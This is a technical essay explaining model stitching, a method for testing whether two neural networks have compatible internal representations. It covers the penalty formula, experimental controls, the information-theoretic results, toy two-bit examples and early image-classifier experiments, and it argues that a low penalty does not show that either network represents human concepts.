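# Model stitching as evidence that two neural networks have compatible representations

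## How model stitching works and what it is used to argue

Model stitching is a method for comparing the internal representations of two trained neural networks. An experimenter joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable connecting layer, then measures how much worse the joined network performs than the second network did on its own. If the drop in performance is small, the second network's later layers can use what the first network's early layers produce. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the technique for image classifiers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* and called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs". In 2021 two groups independently used it to test whether separately trained networks learn similar representations. Most of the debate over stitching since then has been about how strongly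 a small drop in performance supports the conclusion that they do.

### Layers and representations

A neural network is a chain of fairly simple functions called layers. The first layer turns the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a list of numbers. The next layer turns that list into another list, and so on until the last layer outputs an answer, which for a classifier is a probability for each category. Each layer has adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on examples with known answers.

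The numbers a layer produces in response to an input are its activations, and they form the network's representation of that input at that layer. Training rewards correct final outputs, but nobody specifies what the activations in the middle layers should stand for. So two networks of identical design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, can be equally accurate while their middle layers produce quite different numbers for the same photograph.

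Some of that difference is trivial, because the order of the neurons (the units that each produce one number in the list) is arbitrary. Neuron 12 in one network may play the same role as neuron 40 in the other, and a number-by-number comparison would miss this. The question is whether some simple translation turns one representation into something the other network can use.

### The procedure

1. Take two trained networks and freeze them, so that no weight in either one changes again.
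2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Keep the early layers of one network, the sender, and the later layers of the other, the receiver.
3. Insert a stitching layer at the join. It converts the sender's activations into a list of the size that the receiver's next layer takes.
4. Train the stitching layer, and nothing else, on a set of training examples.
5. Test the joined network on fresh examples and compare its score with that of the intact receiver.

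Experimenters usually repeat this at many depths, because two networks may be interchangeable near the input but not near the output. Depending on the paper, the sender is also called the "bottom", "front" or "source" model, and the receiver the "top", "end" or "target" model.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, gave the comparison in step 5 its usual form. Let $g$ be the receiver, $g_{>j}$ its layers after layer $j$, $f_{\le i}$ the sender's layers up to layer $i$, $\mathcal{T}$ the family of permitted stitching layers, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on the task. Then

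$$\text{stitching penalty}=\Big[\inf_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\ \mathcal{L}(g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i})\Big]-\mathcal{L}(g)$$

The circles mean "applied after", so the input goes through $f_{\le i}$, then the stitching layer $T$, then the rest of $g$. The infimum is the lowest loss that any stitching layer in the family can reach.

As a hypothetical example, if the intact receiver misclassifies 6.0% of test images and the stitched model misclassifies 7.5%, the penalty is 7.5 − 6.0 = 1.5 percentage points. If a different sender, perhaps one trained on more photographs, lowers the stitched model's error to 5.2%, the penalty is −0.8 points, and the receiver does better with the borrowed early layers than with its own. Other papers report the stitched model's accuracy as a share of the receiver's, which in the first case is 92.5/94.0, or about 98.4%.

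In their paper, Bansal and colleagues write that a "non-negative" penalty means the sender's representation is at least as good as the receiver's, but by their own formula this should be "non-positive". A positive penalty means that the stitched model has the higher loss, and their appendix treats a negative penalty as the good outcome. They may have made this mistake because they give test accuracy as an example of $\mathcal{L}$ in that passage. The sign would be right for accuracy, but the infimum would then select the worst stitching layer in the family.

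Researchers have not agreed on how small the drop in accuracy must be for two representations to count as compatible. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, require a negligible drop and report that the drop in earlier work was typically around 0 to 10%. A claim of compatibility therefore needs to state both the drop and the task, because two representations may be interchangeable for telling animals from vehicles but not for telling dog breeds apart.

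In practice, experimenters approximate the quantity in the formula by training one stitching layer with gradient descent, hoping that it comes close to the best in the family. A low penalty on fresh examples therefore demonstrates that a working translation exists, but a high penalty shows only that training did not find one.

### How simple the stitching layer has to be

The method depends on the stitching layer being too weak to solve the task on its own. With enough capacity, the layer could learn to rebuild almost any representation from almost any other, as long as the sending network's activations still contain the necessary information. The experiment would then measure the stitching layer's capability. The layer is therefore usually an affine map, in which each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant.

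In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, a representation is a stack of grids called channels, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. The usual stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channel values at every position. It can mix channels but cannot move information between positions. Between two layers of 64 channels each, it has 64 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 4,160 parameters. A transformer, the design behind most current language models and many vision models, works on a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and represents each token as a list of numbers. For transformers, the stitching layer applies the same affine map to each token separately.

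Bansal and colleagues chose these maps so that the stitched model has the same architecture as the receiver, with all but one of its layers taken unchanged from one of the two networks. They also tried convolutions over larger patches, up to 9×9, between two ResNet-18s (a common image classifier with 18 layers), and patch size made very little difference to the test error. This is some evidence that such results do not depend on the exact patch size.

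The claim a stitching experiment can support also depends on which maps the stitching layer may use. If the layer may only reorder neurons, a low penalty means that the two networks' neurons correspond one to one. The claim is weaker if the layer may rotate the whole space of activations, and weaker still if it may apply any affine map. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) first establish that two representations match, then restrict the map to find out how.

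A stitching layer is needed because connecting one network directly to another is far too strict a test. The test would fail even for two networks that were identical except for the order of their neurons. Lenc and Vedaldi tried a direct connection with AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, as the receiver. The hybrid got the top answer wrong on more than 99% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 43% for the intact AlexNet. With a trained stitching layer after the fourth convolutional layer, and a sender trained on ImageNet, the error was 46%.

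At the other extreme, the experimenter could retrain all of the receiver's layers on top of the frozen sender, which is a form of fine-tuning. This test is too lenient because it trains so many weights that the receiver's layers can learn the task from scratch, whatever input they get. Bansal and colleagues report that fine-tuning can fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

This suggests a control, which they also ran for stitching. They connected an untrained sender, with random weights, to a trained receiver and trained the stitching layer as usual. The sender has learned nothing, so any success must come from the stitching layer and the receiver, using whatever image information remains after the sender's random transformation. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), a theoretical paper, proposes the same experiment to measure the stitching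 layer's "unwanted learning".

Bansal and colleagues found that random senders had a high penalty at the later layers and a low one at the early layers. A low penalty near the input is therefore easy to get, even without training. If a trained sender has a penalty of 1 point at the second layer and a random sender has 2 (invented numbers again), the experiment has shown hardly anything about what training put there. At the eighth layer, a penalty of 1.5 points for the trained sender and 60 for the random one would be a real finding. Even so, it would show only that the stitching layer cannot work well with unlearned features, not that the features the trained sender learned resemble the receiver's.

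Some experimenters use a stronger connection and need a further control. Mai and colleagues stitch with a nonlinear two-layer network and train it on tasks that neither original model was built for, so the added network could improve the score just by adapting to the new task. They therefore insert the same network into the sender alone and into the receiver alone, train it the same way, and use those scores as the baseline.

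### What the stitching layer is trained to do

Step 4 does not specify the training objective, and the choice matters a great deal. As in the penalty formula, $f_{\le i}$ is the sender's early layers, $g_{>j}$ is the receiver's later layers and $T$ is the stitching layer; $g_{\le j}$ is the receiver's early layers.

Task loss matching trains $T$ so that the stitched model's output is correct. For an input $x$ with the true label $y$, it minimises the average of

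$$\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\ y\big)$$

A variant replaces the true label with the intact receiver's output $g(x)$, its full set of probabilities, known as a soft label. The stitched model then learns to imitate the receiver, including its mistakes. If the receiver mistakes a photograph of a wolf for a husky, soft labels push the stitched model towards "husky", whereas true labels would push it towards "wolf". Csiszárik and colleagues tried both variants and found the results so highly correlated that they used one name for both. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that the variants can behave differently, and they treat them separately.

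Direct matching ignores the output altogether. It trains $T$ to reproduce the activations that the receiver itself would have had at the join, by minimising the average of

$$\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\rVert$$

Fitting $T$ to match activations directly needs no labels. If $T$ is affine, it doesn't need gradient descent either, because finding the best map is an ordinary least-squares problem. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, solve it from a sample of activations, and several groups use the solution to initialize task loss matching.

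Direct matching penalizes every difference in the activations, including those that the receiver's later layers would have ignored. Task loss matching accepts any activations that yield the right answer, even ones the receiver would never produce by itself, and Balogh and Jelasity argue that this makes its good scores misleading. Other methods compromise between the two. Athanasiadis and colleagues match the receiver's activations from the join through the last layer before the output. Mai and colleagues first match only the receiver's final features, then train on the task.

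Balogh and Jelasity still accept negative results from task loss matching. If the stitched model does not work even with this permissive objective, they take this as evidence that the representations differ. I think this inference needs a qualification.

A stitching failure is evidence of incompatibility only if it persists when the stitching layer is trained differently. When Mai and colleagues joined two large vision models at the second layer, task loss matching from random starting weights reached an accuracy of 25.1%. Training the same stitching layer on the receiver's final features first raised accuracy to 51.7%. Because the two models had not changed, much of the apparent incompatibility came from how the stitching layer was trained.

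### Probes and similarity scores

Researchers often use probes alongside stitching to examine representations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a labelled property, such as "contains a wheel", directly from a representation. If the probe succeeds, the information is there in an easily readable form. But a probe involves no second network, so it cannot show that any other network could use that information. Linear probes also do badly on early layers, where the categories are not yet linearly separable. Stitching works better there because the receiver's later layers separate the categories.

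Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares geometry. Feed the same images to both networks, note which pairs of images each representation places close together, and measure how well the two patterns of closeness agree. With the activations of the two networks in matrices $X$ and $Y$, one row per image and each column centred on zero, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

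where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It needs no training and no task, and it comes out the same whichever network goes first. Bansal and colleagues object that it counts differences of no consequence: add a thousand columns of random noise to a representation and CKA falls, whereas a stitching layer can simply discard them. A penalty also has units that mean something (points of error), and it can differ by direction, so that A's early layers may serve B better than B's serve A. The price is that the result holds only for the task tested. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, add that training the stitching layer costs more computation and makes the result less stable from run to run.

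### Compatible with each other, or with people

Saying that two networks "represent things similarly" may mean that one network can use the other's representation, or that both divide up the world roughly as people do. Stitching tests only the first. It does not test whether either network represents a human concept, meaning a distinction that people already draw and can apply to new cases, or even a labelable concept, meaning a distinction that people could learn to name and apply reliably, as a beginner at birdwatching learns to tell two warblers apart.

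People usually supply the labels for the task, but a network's use of those labels is weak evidence of what its middle layers represent. For example, two classifiers trained on photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass might both learn to output "cow" whenever there is enough green in the lower half of the picture. They could stitch together perfectly even though neither represents cows. The cue they share might equally be a texture statistic for which nobody has a word. Conversely, two networks might both represent a familiar human concept, but in forms so different that no affine map connects them, and the stitching penalty would then be high.

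This matters for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A person who cannot check whether a long proof or a complicated piece of software is sound may hope to look inside the system and find out whether it distinguishes sound work from unsound. That hope depends on the system having a representation that people can recognise or learn to recognise. Learning that a second network can use the same representation does not help the supervisor if neither network's representation means anything to a person. Measuring how much stitching reduces accuracy also requires a task with known answers, which the supervisor does not have for work that nobody can check.

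Agreement among networks is easily mistaken for agreement with people. Bansal and colleagues describe an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internals. Their stitching results favour this scenario, with small penalties even between networks trained in quite different ways. Their example of a shared feature is a curve detector, which people have recognised and named. A reader might then reason that because networks with different random starting weights arrived at the same features, those features must reflect the world rather than an accident of training. Since people learned from the same world, the reader might conclude that the networks must have found what people found.

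Each step is open to doubt. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) disputes even the starting point, reporting that networks can stitch well while representing very different information. Where networks do share features, the world is only one possible cause. Bansal and colleagues themselves attribute the compatibility of identically trained networks to a bias of stochastic gradient descent, the procedure used to train them. Humans did not learn to see by gradient descent on labelled photographs, so if this explanation is right, the agreement between networks is evidence about gradient descent rather than about humans.

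## What a low penalty implies in theory

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that if stitching two networks together causes no drop in performance, the receiver's representation adds no information to the sender's for the task tested. Real experiments only partly meet the conditions for this result, and one step of the proof needs an extra assumption. Even where the result holds, it covers only how two networks relate to a set of labels, so it is not evidence about people.

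### An example with two bits

In a hypothetical collection of images, each image shows a visible shape, either a circle ($u = 0$) or a square ($u = 1$). Each image also carries one of two pixel patterns too faint for people to notice, and a second bit, $v$, records which one. Each bit is 0 in half of the images. Each image has a label, 0 or 1, for the networks to predict.

The sender's early layers keep $u$ and discard $v$, while the receiver's early layers do the reverse. The receiver's later layers output 1 if their input is closer to 1 than to 0.

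First, let $u$ and $v$ both equal the label on every image, so that every square carries pattern 1 and has the label 1. Both networks are always right. The stitching layer only has to pass the sender's number along for the stitched model to always be right too, so the penalty is zero. Yet the two networks respond to different cues. Redrawing a circle as a square without altering the faint pattern would change the sender's representation but not the receiver's.

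If both networks stay frozen but the images change so that the label follows $v$ alone and $u$ is independent of both, the receiver is still always right. The sender's representation is now independent of the label, so the stitched model is right 50% of the time, whatever the stitching layer does. The penalty has risen from 0 to 50 percentage points, although neither network has changed. A penalty therefore depends on the data as well as the networks. Experiments with real networks, using colour, shape and noise as the cues, have confirmed this.

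### Zero penalty as a Markov blanket

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Write $Y$ for the label, $Z_1$ for the sender's representation and $Z_2$ for the receiver's. Then $H(Y\mid Z_1)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once $Z_1$ is known. It is also the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor working from $Z_1$ can reach. (Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers, and it is higher the less probability a classifier gives to the right answer.) The conditional mutual information

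$$I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)=H(Y\mid Z_1)-H(Y\mid Z_1,Z_2)$$

is the amount that $Z_2$ would add for a predictor that already had $Z_1$. If it is zero, $Z_1$ is a Markov blanket between $Z_2$ and $Y$: anyone who knows $Z_1$ would not change their estimate of the label on learning $Z_2$ as well. In the first version of the example, $u$ is a Markov blanket between $v$ and the label, because $u$ already settles the label. In the second version it is not. Knowing $u$ leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty, and $v$ removes it.

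Almudévar and Ortega call $Z_1$ "perfectly stitchable" into $Z_2$ if some stitching layer gives the stitched model the same loss as the intact receiver. They prove that this is equivalent to the Markov blanket relation under two assumptions. The receiver's later layers must extract everything $Z_2$ contains about the label, and the stitching layer must be able to compute any function.

A Markov blanket does imply a zero penalty, provided that a stitched model that outperforms the receiver also counts as a success. If $Z_1$ contains all the information about the label that $Z_2$ does, an unrestricted stitching layer can convert each of the sender's activations into one that the receiver might have produced and that works at least as well. The stitched model's loss therefore can't exceed the receiver's.

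The step in the other direction has a gap. The stitched model works from $Z_1$ alone, so its loss is at least $H(Y\mid Z_1)$. The receiver's loss is $H(Y\mid Z_2)$, because its later layers are optimal. A zero penalty therefore implies

$$H(Y\mid Z_1)\le H(Y\mid Z_2)$$

Almudévar and Ortega conclude from this inequality that $Z_2$ adds nothing to $Z_1$, but that does not follow. The inequality compares only amounts of information, and two sources can contain the same amount without containing the same information.

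For instance, let $u$ and $v$ each match the label on 90% of the images, with independent errors. Either bit alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label. The stitching layer passes $u$ along, and the stitched model does exactly as well as the receiver, so the penalty is zero. But the two bits disagree on 18% of the images, and knowing both leaves only 0.26 bits of uncertainty. Since $v$ adds 0.21 bits of information about the label to what $u$ provides, $u$ is not a Markov blanket.

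The conclusion does follow if the receiver's representation determines the label completely, as in the first version of the example. Then $H(Y\mid Z_2)=0$, so $H(Y\mid Z_1)=0$ as well, and $Z_2$ adds no information about the label beyond what $Z_1$ contains. Most real classifiers don't meet this condition. The 50-layer ResNets that Bansal and colleagues stitched, for example, get about a quarter of ImageNet test images wrong. For such networks, a zero penalty shows that the sender's representation supports equally good predictions, but not that the two representations contain the same information about the label.

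### When the stitching layer is only affine

Experimenters deliberately avoid unrestricted stitching layers, so the theorem does not directly describe their experiments. To cover the restricted case, Almudévar and Ortega use usable information, a concept from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). That paper gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the classical definition, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but someone with ordinary computing power learns nothing from them.

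Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is able to use:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z)$$

Here $f[Z](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ assigns to the correct label, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss that a predictor in the family can reach without any input. The usable information is how much this lowest loss falls when the predictor is given $Z$. If the family includes every predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. Computation can never create mutual information, but with a smaller family it can create usable information, for example by decrypting a message.

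The two-bit example has a version of this too. Take a new sender that stores $u$ in scrambled form. It reads a random bit $r$ from some irrelevant detail of the image and stores two numbers: $r$ itself, and the exclusive-or of $r$ and $u$, which is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. Each stored number alone is a coin toss unrelated to the shape. Together they determine the shape exactly, because the image shows a square whenever the two numbers differ. (This is a one-time pad, a real cipher, with the key stored next to the message.)

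Suppose $u$ is the label for a human concept, the receiver stores $u$ directly, and the stitching layer is affine. The sender's two stored numbers can be (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1), for which $u$ is 0, 1, 1 and 0. A weighted sum with a single cut-off can get at most three of the four right, or 75%, even though the sender's two numbers fully determine $u$.

Training on cross-entropy would do worse still. If the receiver's later layers turn their input into a probability with the usual logistic function, the loss is lowest when both weights are zero and the model gives each answer a probability of 50%. The sender thus contains 1 bit of classical information about the shape, but this family can use none of it. A stitching layer with a small nonlinear hidden layer could recover the bit and reach 100% accuracy.

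The 75% also depends on the receiver. Suppose its later layers output 1 for inputs near 1 and 0 for inputs near 0 or 2. Then the stitching layer could solve the task by adding the two stored numbers. The receiver never produces a 2 on its own, so its normal performance would not reveal this behavior. Balogh and Jelasity found that stitching layers trained on the task loss do feed receivers activations far outside their normal range.

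For restricted stitching layers, Almudévar and Ortega choose the family $\mathcal{V}$ to consist of the receiver's later layers $g_{>j}$, applied either to the receiver's own representation or to the output of any permitted stitching layer $T$. They then prove that

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=\max\Big(0,\ \inf_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\mathcal{L}(g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i})-\mathcal{L}(g)\Big)$$

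where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy. The right-hand side is the stitching penalty, with negative values replaced by zero. (The main text of their paper leaves out the maximum, but the proof in the appendix includes it.) In this sense the penalty is the usable information about the label that the receiver's representation offers beyond the sender's.

"Conditional" has a narrow meaning in this result, however. It would normally refer to how much $Z_2$ adds for a predictor that has both representations, but no predictor in this family takes both at once. Given both, the best the family can do is use whichever gives the lower loss. *Conditional probing* (2021) distinguishes the two quantities. Baselined probing subtracts one probe's score from another's, while conditional probing gives the second probe both inputs, so that a representation gets no credit for repeating what the baseline already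 contained. A stitching penalty is a baselined difference. With two cues that are each 90% reliable, this difference is 0 bits, while the conditional information is 0.21 bits.

### Why success in one direction does not imply success in the other

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar on a task if each is a Markov blanket between the other and the label. Showing this takes two stitching experiments, one in each direction.

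Suppose network A keeps both bits, network B keeps only $v$, and the task is to name both the shape and the pattern, which gives four possible labels. A scores 100%. B can identify the pattern but has to guess the shape, so it scores 50%. With A as the sender and B as the receiver, the stitched model also scores 50%, so the penalty is zero. With B as the sender and A as the receiver, the stitched model scores 50% while A alone scores 100%, so the penalty is 50 percentage points.

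The accuracies of A and B would have revealed that problem. But the two directions can differ even when both networks are perfectly accurate. For example, stitching the early layers of the network with the scrambled bit into the plain network gives at most 75% accuracy. In the other direction, the stitched model is right every time, because the scrambled network's later layers check whether their two inputs differ. An affine stitching layer can give them $u$ and a constant 0, which differ exactly when $u$ is 1.

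To see how often this happens in practice, Almudévar and Ortega trained stitching layers between 12,459 pairs of layers, drawn from 58 image classifiers of 14 designs. All the classifiers were trained on labels, and none was a transformer. The difference between the two directions was most often close to zero, but for many pairs it was large. They compared layers at all depths, so some of the asymmetry presumably comes from joining early layers to late ones rather than from disagreement between networks at the same depth. For practical use, they propose dividing the stitched accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy in each direction and reporting the lower ratio.

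The paper also gives the example of a single network layer, whose input stitches into its output because the layer itself does the conversion. The reverse probably fails because layers discard information, but only if that information matters for the task. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets often stitch with high accuracy even when the sender's layer comes much later than the receiver's. The late layer has discarded most of the image but still determines the label, which is all this task requires. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that their stitching layers found activations that differed from the receiver's usual ones but gave similar results.

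### Fine-grained and coarse tasks

If two representations are functionally similar on a fine-grained task, Almudévar and Ortega prove, they are also functionally similar on every coarser version of it, meaning every task that merges some of the labels. When each representation is a Markov blanket for the other, both give the same probabilities for the fine labels:

$$P(Y\mid Z_1)=P(Y\mid Z_2)$$

The probability of a coarse label is the sum of the probabilities of the fine labels it contains. For example, the probability of "dog" is the sum of the probabilities of all the breeds. If two networks agree on the fine probabilities, they also agree on the coarse ones. In the two-bit example, networks that are functionally similar on the four-way task are therefore also functionally similar on shape alone and on pattern alone.

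The reverse does not hold. Networks A and B above both identify the pattern perfectly, and stitching them in either direction on that task incurs no penalty. On the four-way task, stitching B into A incurs a penalty of 50 points. An experimenter who tested them only on the pattern would see no evidence that B doesn't encode the shape at all.

The guarantee requires Markov blankets, which a zero penalty does not always establish, as the 90% example showed. Suppose the receiver's later layers have one input for the shape and one for the pattern, but its early layers fill in only the pattern and leave the shape input neutral. The sender keeps only the shape. On the four-way task, the receiver always gets the pattern right but gets the shape right only by chance, so it is right half the time. The stitching layer can put the sender's $u$ into the shape input and a neutral value into the pattern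 input. The stitched model is also right half the time, so the penalty is zero. On the coarser task of naming the pattern, however, the receiver scores 100% and the stitched model 50%. This cannot happen if the fine-grained answers are all correct, because a model that gets every breed right also gets every species right.

The failure seems to be uncommon among real networks trained on the same labels. Almudévar and Ortega tested the prediction on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that fall into 20 broader groups. They took networks trained on the 100 classes, froze them, trained a new final layer for the 20 groups, and repeated the stitching. The stitched models' accuracy relative to the receiver's own was consistently higher on the 20 groups than on the 100 classes. Almudévar and Ortega attribute the rare exceptions, which were pairs that already stitched almost perfectly,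 to noise in training.

The finest task of all is to reconstruct the input. Two representations that are similar in this sense contain the same information about the image and are therefore functionally similar on every task that the image determines. A low penalty on a classification task is much weaker evidence. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* shows how the strong kind of similarity limits the penalty. For a squared-error loss and a linear stitching layer, its bound amounts to

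$$\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{stitched}}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{receiver}}}+\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}$$

where $\tilde A$ is the average squared error in predicting the receiver's activations from the sender's, and $\kappa$ is the most by which the receiver's later layers can magnify a difference in their input. If the sender's activations predict the receiver's well, the penalty has to be small, unless $\kappa$ is very large.

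The converse fails, as the paper notes. A receiver might store $v$ together with 99 numbers about the background of the image. A sender that kept only $v$ would predict the receiver's activations badly and still stitch perfectly. Almudévar and Ortega also found this pattern in their networks. Pairs whose activations predicted one another closely nearly always stitched well, but many pairs whose activations did not still stitched well.

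### The penalty has no term for people

The penalty depends only on the layers of the two networks, the family of stitching layers, and the average loss over inputs and labels, so what people can perceive or recognise does not affect it. If people could see the faint pattern but not the difference between circles and squares, every accuracy and penalty in the example would stay the same. We therefore cannot use them to tell which of the two bits is the human concept.

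The cases below cover all four combinations of high or low penalty with the human concept present or absent. The stitching layer is affine in every case. A "scrambled" bit is stored as two bits: a random bit, and the exclusive-or of that random bit with the original.

| Sender keeps | Receiver keeps | Label | Receiver's accuracy | Stitched accuracy | Where the human concept $u$ is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
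| $u$ | $u$ | $u$ | 100% | 100% | both networks |
| $v$ | $v$ | $v$ | 100% | 100% | neither |
| $u$, scrambled | $u$ | $u$ | 100% | 75% at best | both networks |
| $v$, scrambled | $v$ | $v$ | 100% | 75% at best | neither |
| $u$ | $v$ | $u$ and $v$, always equal | 100% | 100% | sender only |
| $u$ | $v$ | $v$, with $u$ independent | 100% | 50% | sender only |

The penalty is not a reliable sign of whether a human concept is present. It is zero in the second row, where there is no such concept, and high in the third, where there is one. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether $v$ is a labelable concept. People might learn to recognise the faint pattern if they were trained on examples with the contrast raised, but the penalties would stay the same.

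This independence is only logical. Among the networks people actually build, those that stitch well may still tend to contain features that people use, perhaps because networks and people learn the same distinctions from a shared world. Testing this empirical claim requires measurements of people.

### The objection that people wrote the labels

A natural reply is that the label in a real experiment is usually a category such as "dog" or "ship", which people chose and applied by hand, rather than an arbitrary bit. Human categories therefore enter the formula through $Y$. If a stitched model sorts photographs into those categories, the sender's representation must contain the information needed to tell them apart.

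A low penalty implies that the first network's layer contains enough information to classify the inputs, but the experimenter usually knew this already. If a network classifies 94% of photographs correctly, each of its layers in sequence must contain enough information to do so, because everything later in the network works from that layer's output. A low penalty also shows that another network's later layers can extract the category from that output through an affine map, which indicates how compatible the two networks' representations are.

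At the final layer, a low penalty adds no information beyond the two networks' own losses. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* considers a receiver whose remaining part is a single linear layer, with weight matrix $W$, and a linear stitching layer with matrix $S$. The stitched model multiplies the sender's representation by $WS$. If the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, $S$ can be chosen to make $WS$ any matrix of the right size, so training the stitching layer is the same as training a new linear final layer for the sender. The paper proves that, under a squared-error loss, the best stitched loss equals the best loss the sender could achieve by itself. The penalty is therefore the sender's loss minus the receiver's, which the experimenter could have computed without stitching.

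Stitching can reveal more when the sender never learned the task. Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to tell animals from objects and stitched it into a network that distinguishes ten categories, including cats, ships and trucks. The first half of the sender's layers worked about as well as the receiver's own, which the sender's accuracy on its own task could not have shown. But this result shows only that the information needed to distinguish the ten categories survives in the early layers, where untrained networks also do fairly well. It doesn't identify the cue that the stitched model uses.

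The labels also reveal little about how a network arrives at a category. The cow classifiers that respond to green grass are one case. Another is the receiver in the first version of the two-bit example, which gets every label right but contains no information about shape. Training the stitching layer on labels makes the test even less sensitive to such differences. Athanasiadis and colleagues warn that a layer trained this way can get the right output by exploiting irregularities in how the networks reach their decisions.

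A low penalty on "dog" also doesn't imply a low penalty on finer distinctions, such as breed or posture. Finer labels help, because with separate labels for shape and pattern, a receiver that ignored the shape would be right only half the time. But experimenters can only label distinctions that somebody has noticed, and people cannot see the faint pattern.

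## Experiments that stitch separately trained image classifiers

In theory, two networks can stitch together perfectly while relying on different cues. How well real networks stitch is an empirical question, and the early experiments all used image classifiers. Those experiments popularized stitching as evidence that separately trained networks have compatible representations.

### Exchanging layers with AlexNet

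The first results come from *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, in which Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet as the receiver and cut it after each of its five convolutional layers in turn. They used three senders of similar but not identical design, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of photographs labelled by scene), and one on a mixture of the two. They always trained the stitching layer on ImageNet's labels. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images for which the stitched model's top answer was wrong. The intact AlexNet got 43% wrong.

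| Join after convolutional layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

At the first two layers, the sender's training data made almost no difference. At the fifth, the loss in accuracy was 7 percentage points for the ImageNet sender and 22 for the Places sender. Lenc and Vedaldi take this to mean that early layers encode images in a generic way, while later layers are specialised for their network's task.

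The zero penalty after AlexNet's first layer is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lenc and Vedaldi did not test an untrained sender. An untrained sender can also have a low penalty near the input, so the result might have been the same without training the sender.

The 22-point penalty is also ambiguous. A network trained on scenes may have discarded the details that distinguish one kind of dog from another, or it may have kept them in a form that the stitching layer could not translate. Training new later layers on the Places network's output could show which happened. If those layers did well, the output must have contained the details.

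### Snowflakes and Anna Karenina

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues used stitching to decide between two accounts of what training does. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces different internal representations, and even two networks that differ only in their random starting weights are incompatible. This is plausible because modern networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. A huge number of different settings of those weights fit the data equally well, and each could produce its answers differently, for instance by memorising particular photographs.

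In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, successful networks have similar internal representations, just as all happy families are alike in the opening line of Tolstoy's novel. This predicts that one successful network's early layers should work in another. Bansal and colleagues also predict that if better networks have better versions of the same features, their early layers should improve a weaker network when stitched into it.

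To test the first prediction they defined a property called stitching connectivity. Take two networks of the same design with $L$ layers, a sender $f$ and a receiver $g$, and stitch them at every depth:

$$S_i=g_{>i}\circ T_i\circ f_{\le i},\qquad i=0,1,\dots,L$$

The sequence starts with the intact receiver, $S_0$, and ends with the intact sender, $S_L$. The two networks are stitching-connected if every model in between has a test loss comparable to the receiver's. Requiring success at every depth rules out untrained senders, which fail at the late layers.

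They ran this test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. They trained two networks from different random starts for each of six designs: three ResNet-18s of different widths, a 164-layer ResNet, a simple five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. Stitching added at most about 3 percentage points of error at any layer. The result was similar when the two networks were trained on separate sets of photographs.

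If the intact receiver misclassifies 6% of images, a penalty of 3 points means 50% more mistakes. But that is small compared with the penalty for an untrained sender at the same late layers, and the snowflakes scenario predicts that stitching will fail at those layers.

Bansal and colleagues conjecture that, for "natural" designs and data, almost all the solutions that stochastic gradient descent reaches are stitching-connected. One pair of networks per design is weak evidence for "almost all", but independent experiments, also from 2021, add support. Csiszárik and colleagues trained about 20,000 stitching layers, averaged ten runs in their main comparisons, and could match, to some extent, every pair of identically designed networks they tried.

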